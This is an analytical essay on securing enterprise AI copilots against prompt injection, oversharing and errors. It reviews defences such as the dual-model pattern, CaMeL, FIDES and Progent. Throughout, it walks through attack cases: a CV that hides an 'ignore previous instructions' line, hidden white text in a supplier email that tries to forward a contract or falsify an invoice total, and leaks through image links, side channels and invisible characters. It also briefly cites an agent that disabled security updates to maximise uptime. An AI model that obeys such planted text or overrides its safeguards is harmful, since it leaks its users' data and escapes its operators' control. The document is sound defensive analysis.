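# Whether secure-by-design principles can make generative AI copilots reliable in enterprise settings

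## How enterprise copilots work and what secure design asks of them

An enterprise copilot is an AI assistant built into workplace software. It answers questions using an organisation's mail, files, chats and calendars, and it may also act for the employee who asked, for instance by sending a message or opening a ticket in another system. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, works inside Word, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. All such products are built around a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next.

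Secure by design is the principle that a product's structure and default settings should limit harm without relying on the customer to add protection. For copilots, this mostly means three practices. Least privilege means giving the copilot only the access a task requires. Isolation means processing text from outsiders in a part of the system that cannot select actions or access private data. Human confirmation means asking a person to approve an action before the copilot carries it out. How much each practice helps depends on the steps the copilot takes between an employee's question and its answer.

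### The path of a request

Sanfilippo gives a typical request in *Copilot for Microsoft 365 Architecture*. An employee asks for a ticket in Jira, a program that teams use to track work. The ticket should cover the changes Jim described in his last email and be due by the next maintenance date. To create it, the copilot needs Jim's email, the maintenance date from the company's records and permission to write to a second system.

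Microsoft describes the first part of the path. The employee types the request, or prompt, into an Office application. Copilot then "grounds" the prompt by searching for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, the set of services through which programs reach an organisation's data. This material can include calendar events, emails, chats, documents and meetings. Copilot adds what it finds to the prompt, sends the prompt to the LLM, and returns the response to the application. It then saves the exchange in the employee's chat history. If the request calls for an action, such as creating the ticket, a plugin or connector passes it to the other system.

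The lookup step has a security purpose as well as a practical one. Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot for Microsoft 365*, written when GPT-4 was the underlying model, contrasts it with fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the organisation's documents. Fine-tuning is expensive and may not respect permissions. A model trained on the payroll file could repeat it to anybody, whereas a copilot that looks up documents for each request can check who is asking.

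Copilot searches with the signed-in employee's own access rights, so a clerk who cannot open the board's minutes cannot get them through Copilot either. The organisation's sign-in rules also apply to Copilot as they do to the rest of Microsoft 365. These controls determine whether the employee may see an item, but they do not check who wrote it or where the answer will go afterwards.

Both matter in the Jira request. The text that reaches the model contains the employee's instruction, Jim's email and the maintenance schedule, one after the other. If Jim works for a supplier, his email is untrusted content, meaning something that neither the user nor the organisation wrote or vouched for. The maintenance schedule is private, and the ticket is an outward channel if outside contractors can read that Jira project. Practical 365 describes other ways data crosses the boundary. A web search sends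 the employee's question out of Microsoft 365 to Bing, and extensions can bring in material from Salesforce, databases and public websites. These features are useful, but together they put private data, untrusted content and an outward channel into the same process.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows instructions in text it was only meant to process. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score whether each CV meets the requirements. One candidate hides an instruction in their CV to ignore previous instructions and approve them for interview. Security researchers call this form indirect because the attacker puts the instruction in a document, an email or a web page instead of typing it into the system.

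Jim's email could work the same way if it contained an instruction in white type to put the finance team's latest messages into the ticket. The employee wouldn't see the instruction, but the model would receive it with the rest of the email, and the copilot would have the access to carry it out.

Older software had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which engineers learned to prevent. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a fragment of SQL into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the structure of the query before adding the user's input, so the database engine never treats the input as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that LLMs have no place for such a barrier. A database engine handles commands and data differently, whereas an LLM only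 processes a sequence of tokens (small pieces of text) and predicts the next one. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, mark untrusted passages, or try to detect attacks, but the underlying technology still has no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, draw the same conclusion from the history of computer security. Buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting (in which a web page runs an attacker's text as code) all arose because control and data shared a channel. Engineers fixed or contained these flaws by structuring the channel, after attempts to recognise malicious input had fallen short. This was possible because SQL has a grammar that a program can parse, whereas English has no grammar that separates an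 order from a quotation of one. Narisetty and colleagues also cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that current models do not usably separate instructions from data and that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably makes them do so.

David C writes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, reasoning from how LLMs work rather than from a proof. For someone buying or building a copilot, the practical consequence is much the same as if he had proved it. He proposes treating the LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a trusted program that a less trusted party tricks into using its powers. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he argues that designers should assume an LLM will be confused and limit the harm that results. Where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he argues, the task may be a poor one for an LLM.

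Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that an assistant with long-term memory can pick up a planted instruction during one search and act on it weeks later in an unrelated session. A chatbot that takes one input and gives one output is not exposed to this attack. Memory, planning and tool access each expand what an attacker can reach.

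### Three different failures

People speak of a copilot "leaking" or "going wrong" in cases that have little in common. It helps to separate three.

Oversharing happens inside the organisation, where access rights are often wider than anyone intended and a copilot's search makes them easy to use. Microsoft's *AI Application Security Series 1* describes an employee who has moved departments but kept access to the old department's data, which Copilot can then include in its answers. No attacker or malfunction is involved, and every access check passes because the employee still has permission to see the data. Before copilots, an employee had to know that such a file existed or stumble on it, which gave the data some accidental protection.

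Exfiltration is the movement of private data to someone outside the organisation. The route specific to copilots is prompt injection. Microsoft has acknowledged and fixed one such technique, EchoLeak, in which a crafted email could make Copilot leak limited internal data without the victim's knowledge. This kind of attack can work even when permissions are set correctly, because the attacker exploits an employee's legitimate access.

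The third failure is a wrong answer or action with no attacker involved. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five counterpart agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, explains why errors persist even when a system looks things up. Developers train LLMs to produce text that resembles material people rated highly, but that training does not teach a model to recognise when it doesn't know the answer, so it produces a plausible one. Even with the right documents, a system may still draw on its training data, and it often does not indicate which parts of the answer came from which source. In Microsoft's example, a copilot suggests the wrong command during a security alert, and only an analyst's review prevents damage. The six agencies also describe an agent that, when told to maximise a system's uptime,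 disables security updates because they require reboots.

The remedies differ as well. Fixing folder permissions does not stop an email from steering the copilot through files the employee is entitled to read, and blocking every channel through which data could leave does not correct a wrong maintenance date. Attacks and errors overlap when an attacker wants a false result rather than a secret. The candidate with the doctored CV extracts no data, but the recruiter gets a corrupted score. Someone who looks only at the output may not be able to tell such an attack from an ordinary error.

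### Where secure by design comes from

The ideas behind secure design date to 1975, when the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a set of principles for protecting information in computer systems. Narisetty and colleagues identify four that carry over to AI agents, including least privilege. Another is complete mediation, which means that the system checks every access instead of trusting an earlier approval. Fail-safe defaults mean that the system denies access unless a rule allows it. Economy of mechanism means keeping the protective part small and simple enough for people to inspect thoroughly.

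A reference monitor implements these principles. It is a fixed program that checks every action against a policy before the action takes effect. Narisetty and colleagues give the classic requirements: the monitor must run on every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify. An LLM is far too large to verify, which is one reason to place the checks outside the model.

Half a century of sound security principles did not make software secure by default. In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published guidance called Secure by Design, calling on software makers to take ownership of their customers' security outcomes. The agencies left the technical principles largely unchanged, but they wanted to change who is responsible for security when a customer leaves a setting at its default.

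Copilots make both halves of this inheritance harder to apply, including least privilege. Microsoft limits Copilot to what the employee may see, which keeps one employee out of another's files. But the Jira request needs only one email and one date, and the copilot handling it can search everything the employee can open. That access is right for the employee but far broader than the task requires. David C passes on a stricter rule from an online exchange between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, who is among those who named prompt injection in 2022. Under this rule, when an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A copilot that had just read a supplier's email would then hold a supplier's rights, and a supplier normally has no right to open tickets in the customer's Jira. The rule is attractively simple, but it would forbid much of what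 people buy copilots for.

The burden has not clearly shifted to the vendor either. For the employee who kept an old department's access, Microsoft recommends that customers apply least-privilege access, role-based controls and data loss prevention (DLP), meaning rules that stop software from processing or sending specified kinds of data. It also advises them to trust AI only with information whose exposure they could tolerate, and to keep Copilot away from the centre of highly confidential workflows. The advice is candid, but Copilot still falls well short of a product built to make such caution unnecessary.

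### Current guidance for copilots and agents

Microsoft has a published design pattern for the injection problem. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* starts from the assumption that some attacks will succeed, and it layers ten measures on top of one another. Several of them depend on software judging text or behaviour correctly:

- "Prompt shields" analyse incoming text for signs of an injection.
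- "Spotlighting" marks external content so that the model can treat it as data.
- Plan drift detection watches a task with several steps for departures from its intended course.
- Critic agents, which are further AI systems, audit inputs and outputs as they pass.

These measures are probabilistic, so they catch only some attacks and occasionally block something legitimate. Others are deterministic, so a rule gives the same result whatever the text contains. The main one is information-flow control, which labels data by trustworthiness and secrecy and blocks actions that the labels forbid. A label on Jim's email would carry over to anything derived from it, and the system could prevent that material from determining where finance messages go. Microsoft adds minimal privileges that expire after use, checks on risky sequences of tool calls, and safeguards inside the individual tools. The user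 also confirms risky actions, which Microsoft describes as the last line of defence.

Microsoft acknowledges that some of the measures add complexity, delay and computing expense, and that the approach produces false alarms and requires continuing investment in tuning. It also claims that the layers "significantly reduce" the likelihood of a successful attack, but gives no figures. The design is well reasoned, but it is unclear how much each layer contributes.

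David C gives priority to deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system can do, and treats marking and filtering as ways of making an attack harder. He warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also warns against any product whose seller claims it can "stop" injection. He sees some value in logging, because attackers usually need several attempts and a run of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

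The fullest government guidance on AI agents from 2026 is the document that CISA (2026) and its partners, including the Australian Signals Directorate, released on 1 May. The agencies distinguish generative AI, which produces content for people to use, from agentic AI, which plans and acts through other software. A copilot that only summarises email is mostly generative, but it becomes agentic once it opens a Jira ticket.

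The 1975 principles appear throughout the agencies' recommendations. For complete mediation, they recommend a central policy check on each request while the agent runs. They illustrate the risk of omitting this check with a fictional customer-support agent, to which the organisation grants broad access at start-up and never re-examines the grant. An attacker compromises a scheduling component, the agent continues to rely on its old approvals, and the attacker moves from account data to billing and refunds. For fail-safe defaults, the agencies recommend that an uncertain agent stop and refer the matter to a person. For least privilege, they cite an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of a permission that is too broad. They also advise separating high-risk agents from the rest and requiring human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. The designers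 or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

The agencies' most consequential advice is that organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give it broad access to sensitive data. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated much the same advice to individuals in August, in a notice about an incident with an AI agent. This standard is severe for an ordinary copilot deployment. A copilot that can send messages and search a whole mailbox, including contracts, complaints, salaries and medical notes, falls outside what the agencies endorse, however well the vendor has built it. They present the limit as provisional, to apply until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

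The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is further behind and does not yet have an official list of security controls for copilots. It maintains a general catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, and plans "overlays" that would adapt it to AI. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, reports that NIST also opened an initiative on AI agent standards early in the year and asked for public comment on how to secure agents. The project page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October 2026, lists an overlay for LLM assistants and two for agents among its proposed use cases. (The project's new name follows a September 2026 executive order under which US agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Only the overlay for predictive AI, a different technology, has even an outline available to download.

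NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published that month and written with the National Security Agency and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although the agencies say they may also apply to deployers. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* picks out some familiar advice: least-privilege access, strict lists of permitted network destinations, and the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The central definition is less helpful for copilots. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary instructed. If a copilot forwards private mail because of a hidden instruction in an email, it has followed an adversary's instruction, so the incident falls outside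 the definition. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports newer CISA guidance, from December, but that guidance is about defending against attackers who use AI.

### What "reliable" means

A copilot is reliable when it meets two measurable conditions. The first is that private data stays where it should, both under attack and in ordinary use, with neither exfiltration nor oversharing. Researchers can measure resistance to attack using the attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. An organisation can measure oversharing by counting what employees can retrieve but should not be able to. The second condition is that results are correct often enough for the task. An employee who will rewrite a first draft anyway can tolerate an error rate that would be dangerous in a copilot suggesting commands during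 a security alert.

Security and reliability can conflict. A copilot that refuses every request leaks nothing but is useless, so researchers who test defences also report utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes with a defence in place. A control that works as intended can also make an answer misleading. In one of Microsoft's scenarios, a finance director asks Copilot to summarise all the quarterly reports, and the organisation's rules keep sensitive board documents out of the summary. Unless Copilot mentions the omission, the director could mistake the summary for a complete one.

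No single kind of evidence covers both security and reliability. An architectural argument can establish that a certain data flow is impossible, provided the checking program is correct and the data is labelled correctly, but it establishes almost nothing about whether a summary is accurate. Attack tests measure leakage and task completion, but only under the attacks tested. Narisetty and colleagues stress that testing against a fixed set of attacks shows resistance only to that set, which readers have repeatedly mistaken for resistance to an attacker who studies the defence and adapts. The six agencies are more pessimistic. They report that the results of current agent evaluations can shift with small changes of wording and only partly reflect real deployments, and they consider the resulting gaps serious enough to make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

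Experiments on people can show whether users notice a dangerous action when a copilot asks them to approve it, which is relevant to both leaks and errors. When researchers demonstrate a leak in a shipping product, they prove that it can happen there, but not how often it does. Records from organisations come closest to ordinary use and are the best source on oversharing, but they contain only what somebody looked for or noticed. Workplace trials are the main evidence on whether results are good enough for real tasks. These trials usually don't include an attacker, so a copilot can do very well in one and still leak the contents of a mailbox in response to a well-written malicious email.

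## The argument from architecture: keeping untrusted text away from authority

The case for isolating untrusted content is that prompt injection works because instructions and data reach the model in one stream, and neither grammar nor training reliably separates them. Designers who want a firm limit on what hostile text can do must therefore enforce it outside the model, in ordinary software that decides which actions may take effect.

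### Testing the argument

Current products give the model its text in a single stream. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that AI agents commonly run. The program keeps a history of messages, each marked as coming from the user, the model or a tool. On every turn, it joins the whole history into a single string and passes it to the model. The model returns either a reply or a tool call, which is a request to run a function such as reading an email. After a tool call, the program runs the function, adds the result to the history and queries the model again.

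The claim about grammar is true of prose but not of everything a model produces. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tool call has a fixed structure, with a tool name and typed arguments such as a recipient and a message body. An agent affects the outside world only through such calls. Software can't reliably work out whose instruction a model is following, but it can parse the requested action and refuse it. Software can also check the structure of very narrow outputs, such as a yes or no, which leave no room for an instruction. The designs below depend on these two exceptions, which is why they protect actions much better than they protect text.

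The claim about training is the easiest to dispute, because training does help. When Shi and colleagues ran a standard set of attacks with no outside defence, 39.9% succeeded against an assistant built on GPT-4o, compared with 4.8% against one built on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection. Better training could plausibly lower that figure further.

A low attack success rate does not guarantee security. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that a defence that catches 99% of attacks fails as security because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, note that image recognition researchers have worked for over a decade on the problem of images altered to deceive a classifier, and it remains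 unsolved. Neither point proves that training can't succeed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues limit their pessimism to the current class of language models. Narisetty and colleagues claim only that training gives no guarantee, and reject the stronger claim that it always fails.

So the conclusion holds for an organisation that needs a guarantee. An organisation that only wants fewer incidents has good reason to use a well-trained model, and it can add limits outside the model as well. The argument doesn't establish whether a copilot with those limits is still worth having, because that depends on the design. The differences between designs are easiest to see by following one request through several of them.

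### The invoice in an ordinary copilot

Suppose an employee asks a copilot to read the latest invoice email from a supplier and send the total to finance. The email gives a total of £8,400, but it also contains an instruction in white type to forward the employee's latest contract to an address outside the company.

An ordinary copilot runs the loop that Costa and colleagues describe. The model requests the email, and the program adds it to the history. The model then works from a string that contains both the employee's request and the hostile line. It might send the total to finance, forward the contract, or do both. The program has no basis for treating the two actions differently, since the employee has the right to take either. In a similar example from Shi and colleagues, the agent carries out the malicious action and then completes the original task, so the user gets the expected result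 and has little reason to look further.

### The dual-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software with no language model in it, passes material between them. For the invoice, it works like this:

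1. The privileged model asks for the supplier's latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name $EMAIL and returns only the name.
2. The privileged model asks for the total in $EMAIL. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $TOTAL.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to send $TOTAL to finance. The controller replaces the name with the value at the moment of sending.

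The hostile line reaches only the quarantined model, which can't forward anything and has not received the contract. The privileged model chooses every action, and its input contains nothing from the email.

Willison allows one exception to the ban on passing text back. If the quarantined model only has to sort a document into one of several fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and then show it to the privileged model. For any other output, the privileged model must see only a name that stands for the text. Willison calls his solution "pretty bad" because it makes the software more complicated and the assistant less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would also undo the protection.

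The pattern also has a flaw. If the employee had asked the copilot to send the total to the accounts contact named in the email, the quarantined model would have supplied the address, and the hostile line could have made it supply the attacker's. The privileged model would then have carried out the steps the employee wanted, in the right order, but sent the total to the attacker. Researchers at Google DeepMind identified this problem in 2025 and designed a system called CaMeL to address it.

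### CaMeL: a plan written as code

CaMeL keeps the two models but has the privileged one write out the whole task as a short program before anything reads the email. Going by Willison's account of the system, the program for the invoice would look roughly like this:

```
email = get_latest_email(sender="supplier")
total = query_quarantined_llm("Find the invoice total", email, output=number)
send_email(recipient="finance", body=total)
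```

The language is a restricted form of Python, which CaMeL's designers chose because models already write Python well. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program line by line and tracks which values it derived from which others. Each value carries tags, which the designers call capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their tags to a policy, a small function that returns "allow" or "deny".

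A policy might allow the copilot to send email only to trusted recipients. In the program above, the recipient comes from the employee's request, so the interpreter sends the message. If the program had taken the address from the email, the address would carry the email's tag, and the interpreter would block the message or ask the employee to approve it. The hostile line about the contract does not change which actions the copilot takes, because the program was complete before the email arrived and no step in it opens the contract.

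CaMeL checks calls one at a time, which limits the rules an organisation can express. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or escalated before the agent finishes. No single call breaks that rule, so a check on single calls can't enforce it. Late checks can also waste work, because the agent may do a long analysis before reaching a step that the policy forbids.

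Their extension, CaMeLoT, examines the program before it runs. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, meaning a map of every point the program can reach and every route between them. It then uses a model checker, a tool that searches such maps exhaustively, to test whether each rule holds on every route. One of their rules for payments is:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

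AG means "in every state on every path", and a value is "tainted" if it derives from untrusted content. Under this rule, the agent may never send money if untrusted content supplied either the recipient or the amount. When a program fails the test, the checker returns the path that breaks the rule, and the privileged model tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT treats a loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so it can reject some safe plans.

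### FIDES: labels on every piece of data

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, takes its main idea from information-flow control. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classes both FIDES and CaMeL as implementations of the dual-model pattern, but FIDES's planner chooses one action at a time rather than fixing the whole program in advance.

Every piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted). The confidentiality label can be as simple as "public" or "secret", but a more useful version lists the people who may read the item. When the system combines two items, the result is untrusted if either part was, and only people who could read both parts may read it. For example, combining an email that the employee and finance may read with a contract that the employee and the legal team may read gives:

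(U, {employee, finance}) ⊔ (T, {employee, legal}) = (U, {employee})

FIDES labels a model's output with the combination (written ⊔) of the labels on everything the model received, because no one can tell exactly which parts of its input the model used.

When the copilot fetches the supplier's email, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the conversation so far. It puts a field into a named variable only if showing it would make the conversation less trusted. The body therefore goes into a variable, but the sender's address might stay visible if a mail server has authenticated it. The planner then uses a quarantined model to extract the total, receives only the name of another variable, and requests a message to finance containing that variable. If the planner read the email body directly, the whole conversation would become untrusted and the system would restrict the planner's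 later actions.

Costa and colleagues describe two policies that the system can check before a tool call. One permits a consequential action only if the tool call and all its arguments are trusted. The other lets the system send information through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the information. Forwarding the contract would violate the second policy because the outside address is not among the contract's permitted readers.

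Under the strict form of the trust policy, the system would block the employee's request to send the total to finance, because the total came from an untrusted email. FIDES labels each argument separately, so an organisation can instead require a trusted choice of tool and a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message body. Costa and colleagues suggest that the permitted readers of an email could be its sender and recipients. The confidentiality check would then also refuse the request, because finance is neither. The organisation would have to widen the label, or drop the confidentiality check where the request comes from a trusted context, on the grounds that the employee meant to share the information.

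For some requests, the planner must learn something about the email. The employee might add, "If the total is over £10,000, tell my manager as well." FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's output to yes or no, then reveal the answer to the planner. A yes or no carries one bit of information, and a choice among eight options carries three. The hostile line could make the answer wrong, but it couldn't pass an instruction to the planner. FIDES includes the type of an output in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source where it would reject free text.

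### Progent: rules on each tool call

Progent, the system by Shi and colleagues, leaves the copilot's single model in place and puts a checker between it and its tools. The checker applies a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on the arguments. Two rules would cover the invoice:

- Allow reading email when the sender is the supplier.
- Allow sending email when the recipient is finance.

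The checker applies any "forbid" rules first and blocks every call that no rule covers. The hostile line still reaches the model, which may generate a call to send the contract to the outside address. That call matches neither rule, so the checker blocks it. It then returns an error message that repeats the employee's original task, which lets the copilot continue and send the total.

Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so Progent has a language model write them. The model writes the first set from the employee's request and the list of available tools, before any untrusted content arrives. Later tool results may show that the task needs different permissions. A model first decides, without seeing the new result, whether the rules might need an update. If so, it drafts the update using the result.

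A solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, compares the draft with the existing policy. If the draft allows no tool calls that the existing policy forbids, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it is an expansion and needs approval. Without approval, the copilot's powers can therefore only stay the same or shrink. If the supplier's email led the model to propose a rule allowing mail to the outside address, the solver would classify the proposal as an expansion, however reasonable the email made it sound. The organisation can set Progent to refuse all expansions, accept all of them or refer them to a person.

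Progent is the easiest of these systems to add to an existing product, because CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent and FIDES requires them to adopt its planner. But Progent doesn't record where a tool call's arguments came from. If the copilot had opened the contract earlier in the same session, the hostile line could lead it to paste the contract into the message to finance. Progent would allow the call because the recipient is correct.

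### The rule behind the designs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the principle most directly. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, the system must make it impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. In practice, this rule needs an exception for endorsement, so that a step influenced by untrusted data may authorise a consequential action only if a trusted source, usually the user, accepts responsibility for it.

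In 1977, K. J. Biba published a model of integrity that ranks the parts of a computer system, and the data they handle, by how trustworthy they are. Narisetty and colleagues apply two of its rules to AI agents. A program that reads data from a lower level drops to that level, and a program may not write to anything above its own level. Under these rules, an ordinary copilot that reads the supplier's email drops to the supplier's level, so it should no longer be able to send the employee's files anywhere. Under the stricter rule that David C passed on from Bista and Willison, a model's privileges fall to those of whoever wrote its input, which has much the same effect.

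The dual-model pattern, CaMeL and FIDES avoid that drop by keeping the planner from reading the email. Progent only approximates Biba's model, because it checks whether a tool call fits the task but not what the model had read before requesting it. A call can therefore satisfy Progent while breaking Biba's rule, as when the copilot sends the contract to finance because the email told it to.

Each design also needs a reference monitor to enforce its rule. J. P. Anderson set out the classic requirements for one in a 1972 study for the US Air Force, and they are useful for finding weaknesses.

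Checking every action is hard. Progent has a mode that requires no changes to the copilot's code, but in that mode it can't control the copilot's built-in tools. FIDES normally checks tool calls and treats the answer shown to the user as harmless. But an answer can leak data, as Willison explained in 2023. If it contains an image whose web address includes private data, displaying the image sends that data to whoever runs the site. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES can check answers too, and a copilot that displays links or images would need it to.

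Verifying the monitor is also difficult. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python features such as flexible data types and error handling make CaMeL's programs hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about information flow. It recommends a language designed for security. CaMeL's restricted Python already omits some troublesome features, including open-ended loops, so the criticism is more a reason to verify the interpreter carefully than to reject the design.

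### What the guarantee leaves out

Even a perfect monitor would leave several routes open to an attacker, the simplest of which is to falsify a total. Suppose the hidden line is an instruction to report the total as £84,000. The quarantined model returns 84,000, which is a valid number, and the copilot sends it to the right people using the right tool. The dual-model pattern, CaMeL, FIDES with its more flexible policy and Progent would all allow this. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude such attacks, in which hostile text changes only other text.

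A stricter policy could stop the false figure, but it would also block the genuine total of £8,400, so the copilot could not complete the task. CaMeLoT's payment rule and the strict trust policy in FIDES both reject any amount that derives from untrusted content, and the genuine total derives from the supplier's email as well. To tell the two figures apart, the company would need a trusted record to compare them with, such as its own purchase order.

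Beurer-Kellner and colleagues fairly point out, in discussing a related case, that an attacker who can corrupt the handling of one document could often get the same result by writing a different document. Here, the supplier could have put £84,000 on the invoice. But hidden text gives the attacker an advantage, because an employee who opened the email to check would see £8,400, while finance would have received a different number.

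Side channels, a more technical gap, reveal private data through the system's behaviour even though the system never sends the data itself. If a copilot contacts a public website only when a contract is worth more than £1 million, anyone who can see the site's traffic learns something about the contract. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two side channels against their own system, including one in which the attacker triggers an error.

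FIDES allows such leaks by design. Its guarantee, explicit secrecy, is that if two states of the company's data look identical to an outsider, they will still look identical after the same series of actions is applied to both. The guarantee doesn't cover what the outsider learns from seeing which actions the copilot chose. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property that would cover this, but it would in effect forbid any action visible to outsiders once the copilot had read something private. Few organisations would accept that restriction to close a channel that usually leaks a little at a time.

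Wrong labels are probably a bigger practical problem. CaMeL and FIDES are only as good as the system that decides which sources to trust. An email from a colleague might look trustworthy even if it contains text pasted from a stranger or an attacker has taken over the account. Narisetty and colleagues note that FIDES, in its deployed form, treats data with a missing label as trusted, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. For their own tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the test set used it. That is a sensible way to get a clear baseline, but an organisation has no such list of attacks for its own mailboxes.

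The user can also defeat the labels by accident. All these designs trust the user's request, so if the employee copies a paragraph from the supplier's website into it, any hidden instruction in that paragraph arrives with the employee's authority. Willison describes the reverse problem, in which hostile text could make the quarantined model write an answer that persuades the employee to copy private data into an outside website. The monitor can't block this because no tool call takes place.

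The policy itself may be wrong. CaMeL's designers concede that somebody has to write and maintain its policies, and Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can do this well. Progent gives this work to a language model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results could lead Progent to loosen its own restrictions. The solver largely answers this objection by identifying every change that expands permissions, but an organisation that accepts such changes automatically is still exposed. The solver also can't detect that the first policy was too generous, since it only compares one policy with another.

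Finally, an attack may use only actions that the task requires. Shi and colleagues give the example of text that makes an agent favour the attacker's product when the user has asked it to choose among several. The user wanted every tool call the agent makes, so least privilege offers no protection.

### Which office tasks fit

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns and apply them to ten kinds of assistant. Two of the patterns are the dual-model pattern and "code-then-execute", which is their name for CaMeL's approach. The other four are simpler:

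- An **action selector** lets the model choose from a fixed menu of actions but never shows it the results. It suits a helpdesk bot that sends people to the right settings page.
- **Plan-then-execute** has the model commit to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. Hostile text can't add a call, but it can change what goes into one.
- **Map-reduce** gives each document to a separate isolated model, then combines the answers. Each answer has to fit a narrow format, so one document can't affect how the system reads another.
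- **Context minimisation** removes the user's own words from the model's input once they have served their purpose. It is mainly for public chatbots, where the user may be the attacker.

In the invoice example, plan-then-execute would be enough to keep the contract inside the company if the plan fixed the recipient and included no step that opened the contract. Map-reduce is useful when the employee asks for the invoices from thirty suppliers, because a hostile email could then misstate its own total but not the other twenty-nine.

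Their case studies suggest that many office tasks fit one of these patterns, with some loss:

| Task | Suitable design | What the user gives up | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send today's calendar to a manager | Plan-then-execute | Very little | Change the body of the message |
| Find and sort files | A separate isolated model for each file | Tasks that depend on comparing files | Put its own file in the wrong place |
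| Answer questions from a database | Code analyses the results, with no model reading them | The copilot's ability to judge whether the results answer the question | Nothing through the database, although a hostile user remains a risk |
| Rank job applicants | A separate isolated model scores each CV | Criteria that nobody set in advance | Raise its own score, but not lower anyone else's |
| Write code using outside documentation | A quarantined model reduces the documentation to a strict technical description | Explanations and examples | Very little, if the format is strict enough |

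Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are fairly optimistic about email, the most important case for a workplace copilot. They think the choice and order of actions should seldom depend on untrusted content, so a fixed plan would limit most users only slightly. For example, a request to tell regular collaborators about a holiday needs a plan that can handle an unknown number of recipients, but the steps are clear from the start.

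Architectural defenses are less reassuring when the copilot writes replies. If the employee asks it to answer an email using information from other recent messages, the incoming email determines what the copilot looks for. A hidden instruction in that email could make it search for something sensitive and conceal the result in the reply using invisible characters. The copilot would still follow the employee's plan and send the reply to the intended person. The dual-model pattern doesn't fully solve this, because the quarantined model needs some private data to write the reply.

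Costa and colleagues offer a more exact way to sort tasks. A task is data-independent if the same steps complete it whatever the data are, as when a copilot sends a total to finance. It is data-dependent if the copilot must read something before choosing the next step. They classified the tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated assistant tasks. Only 5% of the tasks involving email, calendars and files were data-dependent, compared with 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of those in the messaging program Slack. The email figure supports the optimistic view, but AgentDojo's designers wrote these tasks for a test, and no one has shown that real requests divide the same way.

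Narisetty and colleagues regard data-dependent tasks as the deepest unsolved problem in the field. Their example is a request to read an email and, if it proposes a meeting, add the meeting to the calendar. FIDES can handle this request. The quarantined model returns a yes or no on whether the email proposes a meeting, and the planner acts on that answer. A second query then extracts the details without showing them to the planner. The sender still controls what the calendar entry contains, but can't make the copilot do anything else.

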